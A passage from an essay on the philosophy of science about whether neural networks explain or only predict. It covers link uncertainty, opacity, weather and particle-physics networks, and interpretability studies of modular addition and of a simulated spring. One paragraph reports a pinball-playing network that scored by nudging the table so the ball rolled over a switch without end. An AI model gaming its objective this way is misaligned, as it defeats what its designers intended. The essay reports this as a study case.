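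Sullivan thinks the network was poorly linked to its target. The researchers had wrongly assumed that patients who do well in hospital would also do well at home, and they discovered the mistake without looking inside the network. Räz and Beisbart cite the same case as an example of a model succeeding for the wrong reasons. They anticipate the reply that this is just link uncertainty, and respond that the features a network uses, and how it combines them, are facts about the network itself. They conclude that the two problems can't be cleanly separated, since learning more about a model can reduce link uncertainty and vice versa.

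They seem to be right about this. The researchers didn't look inside the network, but they needed a model they could understand, and they had to believe that the network resembled it. Sullivan herself grants that the weak evidence linking the network to the world made its opacity a greater barrier.

The case gives less support to another of Räz and Beisbart's proposals. They hope for proofs of a limit on how badly a network can do on new data, which would make it less likely that the network relies on misleading correlations. They point out that researchers don't fully understand why networks do well on new data. When Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels on training images, the networks still learned to reproduce them, which they could only do by memorising. Yet networks with the same capacity to memorise do well on new images when the training labels are correct.

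Such proofs usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the old. The pneumonia network could have met that kind of guarantee, because asthma patients did have a low death rate as long as hospitals kept treating them in intensive care. But a guarantee about new hospital patients would not have covered patients at home. Judging the risk to them took medical knowledge, as Sullivan's emphasis on outside evidence would lead one to expect.

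### Networks as toy models

Another worry is that networks may be too unlike their subjects to represent them. In *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), Sullivan answers that toy models, which are extremely simple and heavily idealised, are also very unlike their subjects. In Schelling's model of segregation, moving is free, anyone can take any vacant house and institutional racism doesn't exist. People learn from the model even though no city is like that.

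Sullivan explains this with an account of representation by the philosopher James Nguyen. On his account, the important question is whether people have a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the world. The key for Schelling's model translates the result that segregation is inevitable on the board into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. She suggests treating the melanoma classifier the same way. The fact that it classified a certain mole as melanoma would translate into the claim that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma.

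Sullivan uses this account to answer Elay Shech and Michael Tamir, who object that processing the data can make a network less representative. The melanoma classifier takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its makers had to shrink the originals. She borrows Nguyen's comparison between an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama and one with inverted colours. The inverted picture looks less like him, but people who know about the inversion can learn the same things from both. The comparison isn't perfect, because anyone can reverse an inversion, whereas shrinking an image destroys detail for good. The classifier's accuracy suggests that enough detail survived for diagnosis, though not necessarily for other purposes.

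Sullivan finds idealisations throughout machine learning. For example, she says that a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, rests on the assumption that its inputs are causally independent. This is too strong, because such a network can learn how two symptoms together affect a prediction, but its design does not specify whether one symptom causes the other.

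Duede likewise concludes that deep learning models represent their targets in the same way as highly idealised models do. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review of the field, also allows that networks can serve as toy models, but adds that researchers have to assess how the networks are linked to the phenomena. Kieval objects that people who use generic networks don't interpret their parts as they would the parts of a toy model.

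For a neural network, Sullivan expects translation to take two steps. An interpretability method has to identify the features the network relies on, and scientists then have to connect those features to the world. She admits that perhaps nobody knows the right translation key for a given network, and that opacity may start to be a problem at this point. The interpretability method is itself an idealised model and can go wrong. With Schelling's model, people can skip the first step because they already know the model's rule.

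She offers a fallback for readers who still think representation requires similarity. They can set representation aside and ask whether a network's idealisations fail, for instance by distorting the factors that make a difference to the outcome. But she doesn't define what counts as failure, which she leaves for future work, so scientists can't yet use the fallback to decide which networks to trust.

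### What the missing link is

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, also argue that "link uncertainty" is ambiguous. A link can fail empirically, if nothing connects the model to its target, or representationally, if the model and its data don't adequately represent the target. Sullivan largely welcomes the distinction and applies it to the pneumonia network. The connection between asthma and survival was real, so the empirical link held, but the data represented the risk to patients in hospital, not the risk the researchers cared about. Sullivan doubts that the distinction changes how opacity relates to understanding.

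Shech and Tamir disagree more sharply with Sullivan about irrelevant details. They compare some features of a model to the colour of a map's ink, which never matters, and others to the map's layout, which can matter. Sullivan replies that relevance always depends on what people want to understand. A map of the New York subway has to connect the stations correctly, but it doesn't matter how a computer worked out the connections. Even the choice of programming language becomes relevant if someone wants to know why the software crashes.

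Shech and Tamir also propose that people can use a network to understand the relationships between features in the data, but that expecting causal explanations as well is inappropriate. They think that studying the hidden layers can improve this understanding. Sullivan objects that scientists use relationships in data to learn about the world. On her view, the network suggests an explanation but isn't itself one, and further research has to support what it suggests.

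Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan expects too much of networks as sources of explanation and misidentifies what is missing. Networks discover informational dependencies, in which one quantity carries information about another, but people don't know which causal mechanism lies behind a dependency. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty" and classes networks as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without giving the mechanism. Boyle's law is an example. Boyle and his contemporaries established that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, long before physicists could explain this by the motion of molecules.

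Jensen's proposal almost reverses the comparison with Schelling, who had a fully specified mechanism but no evidence that it operated in real cities. Deep Patient's makers had evidence from hundreds of thousands of people but no mechanism. A network trained on barometer readings and storms would likewise capture a reliable dependency without any account of air pressure.

The face classifier fits this description too. Its success is good evidence that the photographs carried information about sexual orientation. The dispute is over whether that information came from bone structure, grooming or the choice of picture. Still, not all doubts about the link are doubts about mechanism. A dependency found in one set of data may not hold elsewhere, as with the melanoma classifier and darker skin, and people can discover this without knowing the mechanism.

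### How much of the thesis survives

Sullivan is right that evidence about the world is necessary and that transparency cannot replace it. The y + z network in the river example was easy to read but wrong about where the streams meet. She is also right that people can ignore most of a network's arithmetic, just as they can ignore the path of a single coin on Schelling's board.

Her stronger claim, that people don't need to understand networks better than they do now, fails for explanatory understanding. Clark could test Schelling's explanation by studying preferences because he knew the explanation depended on them. To test Deep Patient's predictions of schizophrenia in the same way, a researcher has to know which information in the records the predictions depend on. Otherwise, a further study may confirm that the predictions are accurate, but there is no stated explanation for it to confirm.

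Sullivan comes close to accepting this. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, she writes that the importance of different features bears on how to reduce link uncertainty, and that scientists have to work out in each case which aspects of a model they need to know. How much detail that requires remains in dispute. In the pneumonia case, a list of the most important features would probably not have been enough, because the researchers needed to know that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma is an obvious factor for a pneumonia model to include, so its presence on the list would have looked reassuring.

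## The view that networks predict without explaining

Once the pneumonia researchers saw the rule about asthma, they could say what was wrong with it. Sceptics about neural networks doubt that people can usually do this. They accept that networks predict well, often better than anything else scientists have, but think the predictions come without explanations. The philosopher Florian Boge, who has developed this view in detail, argued in 2022 that networks are instruments whose parameters do not represent anything about what the networks predict. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), he adds that a network may still develop internal structures that function as concepts, possibly including concepts that no human has.

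### Parameters without content

When physicists model a pendulum that gradually comes to rest, every symbol in their equation stands for something, such as the pendulum's position, the time or the friction. A chemist can use the same equation for a chemical whose concentration rises and falls around a baseline, but must give the symbols new meanings. Boge points out that users of a neural network interpret only its inputs and outputs. The weights in between are just the values that made the predictions accurate.

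He illustrates this with a tiny network for "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to build it uses two hidden units. Unit P adds the inputs. Unit Q does the same, then subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is P − 2Q. With inputs 1 and 0, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 1. With inputs 1 and 1, P is 2 and Q is 1, so the output is 0.

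Suppose a network's inputs are the positions of two switches on a staircase, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. The network always predicts the lamp's state correctly by doubling a quantity and subtracting it, but nothing in the lamp's wiring does this. The weights would be exactly the same if the inputs were the truth values of two sentences and the network predicted whether exactly one was true.

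An interpreter could still notice that Q is active only when both switches are up. Boge accepts that people can label units this way. But he thinks of a model as a tool that somebody uses to represent something, so he denies that a network contains a model of its own before an interpreter supplies one. His claim therefore depends partly on how he defines "model". Q varies with the switches and affects the output whether or not anyone has labelled it, and tracking depends on facts of that kind.

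A model can lack realism without lacking content. Schelling's checkerboard is unrealistic, but its parts stand for people and their preferences. With a network, scientists have to supply the connection to the world themselves. Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe this process in a search for a new particle. Physicists first interpret electric currents from a detector as energy that particles left behind. They then train a network and work out what its output represents, such as how much more probable the data are if the particle exists than if it doesn't. Finally, they connect that ratio to a theory of the process that produces the particle, and the theory provides the explanation.

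### How a network computes and what it has picked up

Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity. How-opacity is ignorance of how a network learns and computes its function. What-opacity is ignorance of what the network has picked up from the data, meaning the features its success depends on. Complicated computer simulations are also how-opaque, but programmers choose the relationships a simulation computes, so he thinks traditional models have nothing like what-opacity.

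His main example comes from the kind of physics done at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where physicists smash protons together and look for signs of short-lived particles. Such a particle usually decays before it reaches a detector, so they reconstruct its mass m from the energies E and momenta p of the particles it decays into. For two decay products, in units that set the speed of light to 1,

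m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

A photon's momentum equals its energy in these units. Suppose two photons each have an energy of 62.5 gigaelectronvolts. If they fly off in opposite directions, their momenta cancel and m is 125, the mass of the Higgs boson. If they fly off at right angles, their combined momentum and m are both about 88. Physicists plot m for a large number of collisions, and a new particle appears as a bump in the plot.

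In 2014, Pierre Baldi, Peter Sadowski and Daniel Whiteson tested whether a network needs people to do this calculation for it. They simulated collisions with and without a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson and trained several programs to tell them apart. Some versions received only low-level data, such as the momenta of the detected particles, and others also received the reconstructed masses. The masses greatly helped a network with a single hidden layer and a method based on decision trees. A deep network did almost as well without them, and it did worse when it received only the reconstructed quantities. The physicists concluded that it was discovering the information in the masses itself. Boge notes that the deep network's advantage was smaller in another test with different hypothetical particles.

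Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek ran a more direct test in 2018 with a method they called data planing, by analogy with planing wood. They weighted the simulated collisions so that the histogram of masses became flat. If 1,000 collisions have one mass and 50 have another, each of the 1,000 gets a weight of 1/1,000 and each of the 50 a weight of 1/50, so both masses count equally. The physicists simulated two versions of a hypothetical particle called Z′. For one version, the network did no better than chance once the masses were flattened. The other version also affects the angles at which electrons and positrons fly off, and there the network still did somewhat better than chance until the physicists flattened a measure of those angles as well.

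Chang and colleagues learned which quantities the network needed without examining its weights, so they reduced what-opacity but not how-opacity. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby had done the reverse in 2017. They measured how much information hidden layers carried at each stage of training, and found that the layers first gained information about the correct output and then lost information about the input. Their inputs were arbitrary patterns of dots, so the result concerned only the process of learning. Other researchers later showed that this pattern of gain and loss depends heavily on the activation function. Boge infers that researchers can reduce either kind of opacity without reducing the other.

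Data planing changes the data without directly manipulating the network's internal states, a limitation he doesn't emphasise. The results show that the network relied on information correlated with mass, but not that any internal state represented mass or that later layers used it as the physicists' formula does.

### Features for which nobody has a concept

Chang and colleagues knew which histogram to flatten because physicists already had the concept of mass. Boge worries about cases in which a network relies on a feature that nobody has thought of.

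Boge is reluctant to say that networks have concepts. A person's concept of a tree is fairly stable, combines with other concepts and grows richer as the person learns more. He defines a functional concept proxy as an internal structure that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not all. Part of his evidence comes from David Bau and colleagues, who studied a network that generates realistic pictures and found units whose activity correlated with trees, although nobody had trained the network specifically to draw them. As they set more of these units to zero, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But other units produced meaningless artefacts, such as greyish-violet smudges. A person who knows what a bed is would be unlikely to learn to associate beds with smudges, so Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

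A network can rely on the wrong feature. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but it was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case in a network that beat human players at a pinball video game. Without using the flippers, the network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. This worked in the video game, but that much nudging would probably end the game on a real pinball table.

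In the Actually Smart Hans problem, a network succeeds because it relies on real features that still predict well in new data, but humans have no concept for those features. Scientists would then have reliable predictions but could not explain why they were reliable or build a theory that matched them.

Useful features can be invisible to people. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues built a set of images in which the only useful features were fragile ones, which a slight change to the image can destroy. A network trained on these images still did very well on ordinary test images, so the fragile features were real regularities. But they might be regularities in how people collect photographs rather than in the objects photographed.

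The physics examples are less alarming than the general argument. Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum, and made it compress the data into three units. One unit tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Boge points out that this was easy to see because the researchers knew which constants to plot against the units. He doubts that the concepts of quantum mechanics, which physicists struggled to develop, would be as easy to read off. He may be right, but every quantity these physics networks turned out to need was one that physicists already used. The studies were benchmarks with known answers, so they could hardly have shown anything else. Boge presents the problem as possible, not inevitable, and he expects interpretability methods to help in some cases.

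The problem arises naturally in searches for unknown particles. Boge and de Regt discuss a search method that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow layer and then reproduce it. Physicists train the autoencoder on images of familiar jets (sprays of particles) and treat any jet it reproduces badly as a possible anomaly. Marco Farina and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with jets from top quarks as the anomalies, and it worked even when up to 10 per cent of the training images were anomalous.

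Thorben Finke and colleagues then trained the network on top-quark jets and treated the ordinary ones as anomalies. The network did worse than picking jets at random. Top-quark jets have more structure, and the original network had probably just been bad at reproducing complicated images. Boge and de Regt conclude that the method becomes robust only if physicists have some theoretical idea of the anomaly they are looking for. That makes it less likely that a network will soon go far beyond human theory.

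### A weather forecast as an argument

Boge's argument depends on his idea of what a model is. Beisbart reaches a similar conclusion from conditions that many accounts of explanation share. He considers scientists who have trained a network and use it successfully but know little else about it, and asks whether they understand why the predicted events happen.

His example is a group of 32 weather networks that Jonathan Weyn and colleagues described in 2021. They forecast four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, on a global grid. The networks used the same kinds of data from two earlier times, along with some information about terrain and sunlight. Their combined forecasts were only slightly less accurate than those of a leading conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and later networks have outperformed conventional models.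 Weyn and colleagues used almost no scientific knowledge about weather to build theirs.

Since Beisbart treats explanations as arguments, he reconstructs the argument behind a forecast:

- The inputs correctly describe the atmosphere at the start.
- The atmosphere behaves in such a way that the network's function correctly turns these inputs into a later state.
- Therefore, the outputs correctly describe the atmosphere at the later time.

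A good forecasting record is a reason to believe the premise about the network's function. But nothing shows that this premise contains what an explanation needs, such as a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that unifies many phenomena. For instance, the x + y and y + z networks in the river example compute the same function, so the premise is true of both, although only the x + y network matches the river's layout.

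The programmers of a conventional weather simulation assume that air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids and follow from conservation laws. Those equations also apply to other systems, such as water in a pipe, whereas nobody has reason to think that the networks of Weyn and colleagues can predict anything except weather. A user who can't follow the simulation's calculations can still know that it contains a law. For Beisbart, then, the fact that nobody can describe what a network does in terms of the atmosphere is a bigger problem than the length of its calculation.

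One might object that this test is unfair, since someone who merely runs a weather simulation may not understand the weather either. Beisbart replies that somebody needed explanatory knowledge to build the simulation, while people can train a network without any. Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network, but this doesn't persuade him because they had built other parts of Newton's mechanics into it, which he calls "explanation in, explanation out".

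He mentions another difficulty, which he considers less important. The networks produce lists of numbers, and a thunderstorm is a pattern that someone has to find in them. An argument leading to all those numbers includes much that has nothing to do with the storm. A network that had "thunderstorm" as one of its outputs wouldn't have this difficulty.

### What people can learn by running a network

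Beisbart allows that networks can provide understanding in weaker senses. Someone who runs a weather network many times may develop a feel for the conditions that lead it to predict a thunderstorm. He counts this only as objectual understanding, because the person still has no explanation to reason from. The person could also use the network to work out what would happen under other conditions, but then the understanding would belong to the person and the computer together. A climate model may still help people understand the climate when a network replaces one part of it, such as its treatment of convection.

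More importantly, people can compare several runs of a model to find information that belongs in an explanation. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger discuss a machine learning model trained on global temperatures and on the factors that alter the Earth's energy balance. The model was not a neural network, but Beisbart thinks a neural network could do the same job. It reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influences, which suggests that these influences are at least part of the cause. Helen Meskhidze describes a similar use of networks that imitate simulations of the universe. Researchers can run them repeatedly to find out which cosmological parameters produce the observed distribution of matter.

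The barometer shows how this method can fail. Changing the needle's position in the input changes the network's forecast, but only because air pressure, the actual cause, is missing from the inputs. As Beisbart says, researchers can rule out such omissions only if they already know a lot about the correct explanation. Even when the method succeeds, it identifies a cause but not the law or mechanism by which that cause acts.

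### Whether prediction and understanding trade off

Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that as models in computational neuroscience become better at prediction, they provide less understanding. She thinks that even if researchers could write down exactly what a network computes, the result would be too complicated to understand.

One of her examples is the decoding of arm movements from neurons in the motor cortex. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues introduced a simple method in 1986. It represents each neuron by an arrow in its preferred direction of movement, makes the arrow longer the more the neuron fires, and adds up the arrows. If a "right" neuron and an "up" neuron fire equally, the sum points diagonally. If the "up" neuron then fires more, anyone can see that the sum will swing upwards. The method rests on false assumptions,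 including that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. A network that David Sussillo and colleagues built in 2012 is more accurate, but its equations are nonlinear and have many more terms, so nobody can anticipate its behaviour just by looking at them.

The trade-off between prediction and understanding can't be universal. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modeled the nerve impulse with equations that had only four variables. Their model provided both prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta's claim is more plausible for systems that no short set of equations describes well.

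Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. They deny that neuroscientists therefore learn less about the brain, since understanding a model is different from using it to understand a phenomenon. In their example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two numbers, and he always gets the sum right. Alice's model includes all five factors, but she leaves one out and sometimes mixes up the multipliers for the others. Her predictions are still better than his, so Crook and Kästner credit her with understanding the behaviour better.

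The example leaves out the harder part of the problem. Alice knows which factors her model contains and roughly how much each one counts, but Deep Patient's developers had no such list. Crook and Kästner distinguish between an explanation that is complicated and one that training doesn't supply and people have to extract from the network. Alice's explanation is only complicated. Crook and Kästner hope that interpretability methods will extract explanations from networks, and they say it is an empirical question whether complex models lead to deeper understanding. Boge and de Regt reply that if a model is completely unintelligible, scientists can no longer anticipate how the phenomenon will behave. They add that scientists need some grasp of their models to construct and improve explanations.

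Crook and Kästner give a better example, a study of working memory by Leo Kozachkov and colleagues. The researchers trained networks to remember items during a delay. In some of the networks, the strength of connections could change temporarily, as some neuroscientists believe it does in the brain. Both kinds of network coped with distractions, but the networks with changeable connections performed better after losing connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. This is some evidence that temporary changes in connections contribute to working memory, and nobody had to decipher the learned weights to get it. Because the researchers chose the difference between the networks, this approach can test a proposed mechanism but is less suited to finding a new one.

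### Whether the mechanism is absent or only unknown

"Networks predict without explaining" could mean that networks contain no mechanism of the phenomenon, or that nobody knows whether they do. Beisbart defends only the second claim. He says that a weather network might contain laws or causal information, and he corrects Boge on this point. The weights are easiest to describe as properties of artificial neurons, but they could still carry explanatory information. He also requires the network to use any explanation it contains, which Boge's account leaves out.

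Boge's own cases also don't establish that networks in general lack representations of mechanisms. SciNet had units that matched the pendulum's constants, and Chang and colleagues' network depended on information about mass. The best evidence that something is missing comes from particular failures, such as the autoencoder that could not find ordinary jets. Researchers discovered that fault by changing the task, and it provides little evidence about other networks.

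Beisbart has no objection in principle to inferring from correct predictions alone that a network contains the mechanism, provided the predictions cover an extremely broad range of cases. He thinks the range of present networks is too narrow, so they may be relying on correlations. But as with the barometer, more cases of the usual sort would not be enough. Correct predictions under changed conditions, such as those in tests of weather models, are stronger evidence, though a network that made them might still contain only a how-possibly explanation.

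As long as people don't know what a network's internal states do, the sceptics are right that the network doesn't explain the data to them, because people cannot reason with an explanation they cannot state. But scientists could change this by finding out what those states do.

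## The view that opening up a network can show which mechanism it has learned

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causal steps by which a trained network's internal states turn input into output, much as a biologist looks for the steps by which a cell copies its DNA. If a network has learned the mechanism behind its data, those steps should reveal it and give people an explanation they could state and reason with.

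### Methods from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Methods such as saliency maps explain one output at a time, and no number of these explanations adds up to an account of how the whole network works. Biologists split a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the organism (localisation) and put the parts back together in a model (recomposition).

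Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that influenced the classification doesn't explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's individual units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

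Rabiza describes a more detailed case, the curve detectors that Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied in the image classifier InceptionV1. They sorted the units in the first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Units that respond to simple stripes feed units that respond to lines, which feed the units that respond to curves. The researchers also set out to write this algorithm into a new network from scratch, which is a demanding check because a part they had misunderstood would probably not work.

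These studies explained how two networks process images, but they added nothing to our knowledge of apples or curves. The claim that a network's internal steps also reveal something about the world needs further argument.

### Why a network might contain an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that if a network does well on new data, its internal computations contain an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They reason that the world has regularities, so people can describe it more briefly than by listing every observation. For an idealised pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of positions. Data sampled from the world inherit these regularities. A network that only memorises its training data will fail on new data, so one that does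 well must have picked up some of the regularities.

They define an extracted explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, not merely if it gives the same outputs. Their approach also depends on the conjecture that people can understand the extracted explanations, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They accept that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if this conjecture is false, and that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb.

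The argument is weakest where it moves from regularities in the data to the process behind them. The barometer network, for example, would predict storms well on new days without having learned what happens when someone pushes the needle. Doing well on new data shows that a network shares some structure with the data. To check how much structure it shares with the process, researchers can study a network whose data source they know completely.

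### Adding by rotation

The best-understood example is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. They gave it the answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

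Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations what the network was doing. On a 12-hour clock, the method would be:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour. The 7 becomes 210° and the 8 becomes 240°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°.
3. Read off the number at 90°, which is 3.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

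cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 210° and 240°, the cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the values for 90°. The network never has to subtract the full turn, because 450° and 90° have the same sine and cosine. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, gets −1.

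On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five circles, on which consecutive numbers were about 45° to 166° apart. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

A formula of this kind accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers substituted the formula for the actual scores, the loss on unseen pairs fell by about four fifths. Removing the five frequencies that correspond to the circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. The network therefore used the circles, and they were not just a pattern in its activations.

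The researchers could also explain the grokking. The circles developed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped later, after a penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the result to an image-generating network that does modular addition on pictures, and reports similar periodic features and the same trigonometric identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to modular multiplication, which had looked much harder to interpret because the networks seemed to use every frequency at once. Arranging the numbers by their discrete logarithms, meaning their positions in a list of powers, made the pattern simple. On a seven-hour clock, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2 by 6 then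 means adding their positions, 2 and 3, and taking the fifth number in the list, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplication thus becomes addition, which a network can do by rotation.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks trained on the same task may work differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One was standard, and in the other they fixed the attention weights, which normally let a transformer multiply its inputs together. They concluded that the standard transformer added angles, which they called the clock algorithm, and that the altered one used a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

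The pizza algorithm uses the point midway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, and doubling gives 90° again. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 on the clock lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

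A network that uses midpoints should do worse on numbers that are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the altered network to one of its circles, it answered 33 per cent of pairs correctly and failed completely when the numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles it answered 91 per cent correctly, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. For a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the altered network's output scores and the clock formula 75 per cent.

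In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the apparent finding that a network's internal steps depend on a minor design choice. If they did, we could learn less about the world from those steps. The researchers studied hundreds of trained networks and analysed all the units with the same frequency as a group, whereas earlier researchers had often looked at single units. Both of Zhong's designs, including a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published, arranged the pairs of numbers on the same kind of disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. A third design, which received the two numbers side by side, arranged them on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc is a flattened version of that torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally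 in practice.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues describe more abstractly what the networks have in common. Each group of units narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, such as every fourth number, and together the groups single out one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers.

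Whether there are one or two algorithms depends partly on how much detail one counts. But the disagreement also concerns facts about the first layers, and the original account seems to have been wrong about those, even though it had passed unusually strict tests. Researchers can have a formula that matches a network's outputs very closely and still be mistaken about some of the steps that produce them.

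### What produced the sums

The network computes the right function, but it does not track the program that produced its training data. That program added two numbers and kept the remainder after dividing by 113, without using rotations. In the 12-hour version, the program adds 7 and 8 to get 15, then reduces 15 to 3. The state that determines the network's answer is a rotation, which is the same for 15 as for 3. If a programmer deleted the remainder step, the program would output 15. Researchers could not make the corresponding change in the network, because none of its states corresponds to that step.

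Now suppose the data had come from a mechanical clock, with someone moving the hand forward 7 hours and then 8. The numbers would be identical, and training on them could produce the same network. This time its rotations would match the mechanism well. Examining the network could not show which of the two processes had produced the data.

This also limits what people can infer when many networks independently learn the same structure. Hundreds of networks learned circles here, although the source of the data contained none. Their agreement reflects a symmetry that the program and the mechanical clock share: adding 1 always moves to the next number, and 113 such moves lead back to the start. Any process that produces these answers must have that symmetry. So the researchers did learn something true about the data source, but many possible mechanisms share it.

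### A transformer and a spring

A weight bobbing on a spring is closer to the systems that scientists study. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained transformers to predict each simulated weight's next position x and velocity v from earlier ones. Without friction, the motion depends on a single property of the system, ω₀, which is larger for a stiffer spring or a lighter weight.

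The researchers considered three methods that a transformer might use. A linear multistep method combines rates of change from several earlier moments. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest moment and adds successive corrections. Both are accurate only for short time steps. The third, the matrix exponential, is exact for steps of any length:

new x = x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

new v = v cos(ω₀Δt) − ω₀x sin(ω₀Δt)

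Here Δt is the length of the step. Suppose ω₀ is 2 and the weight starts at rest at x = 1. After a quarter cycle, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the new position is 0 and the new velocity is −2. A Taylor expansion with only one correction would leave the weight at 1 and give a velocity of about −3.1.

Each method requires the network to work out certain numbers, which the researchers call intermediates. For the matrix exponential, these are the four numbers that multiply x and v. Kantamneni and colleagues propose four criteria for claiming that a network uses a method:

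1. A probe can read the intermediate from the hidden states.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They developed these criteria on a simpler task, predicting y = wx after seeing examples with the same w. Even on this task, a network can predict y without computing w. If x = 2 gives y = 6, a network can predict y for x = 4 by calculating that w is 3, or by doubling the 6 because x has doubled. When the researchers tried to set w to 0.5 inside 25 networks of different sizes, they succeeded fully in four, partly in five and not at all in sixteen.

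The spring gave clearer results. The table shows the scores for each method without friction, and for the matrix exponential with friction.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential | Matrix exponential, with friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
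| Largest share of hidden-state variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | No score |

For the intervention, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, which is a weak standard, but the errors were about a tenth of those with the other methods. When the researchers altered the time step in the rebuilt state, the network's predictions changed accordingly.

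The probe scores alone would misleadingly suggest that the networks used all three methods. Kantamneni and colleagues constructed artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential only, and probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real networks, so those two methods had probably left no traces of their own. The weak results with friction are a reason for caution, and the researchers do not rule out that the networks combined the matrix exponential with something other than the methods they tested.

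### Many explanations for one network

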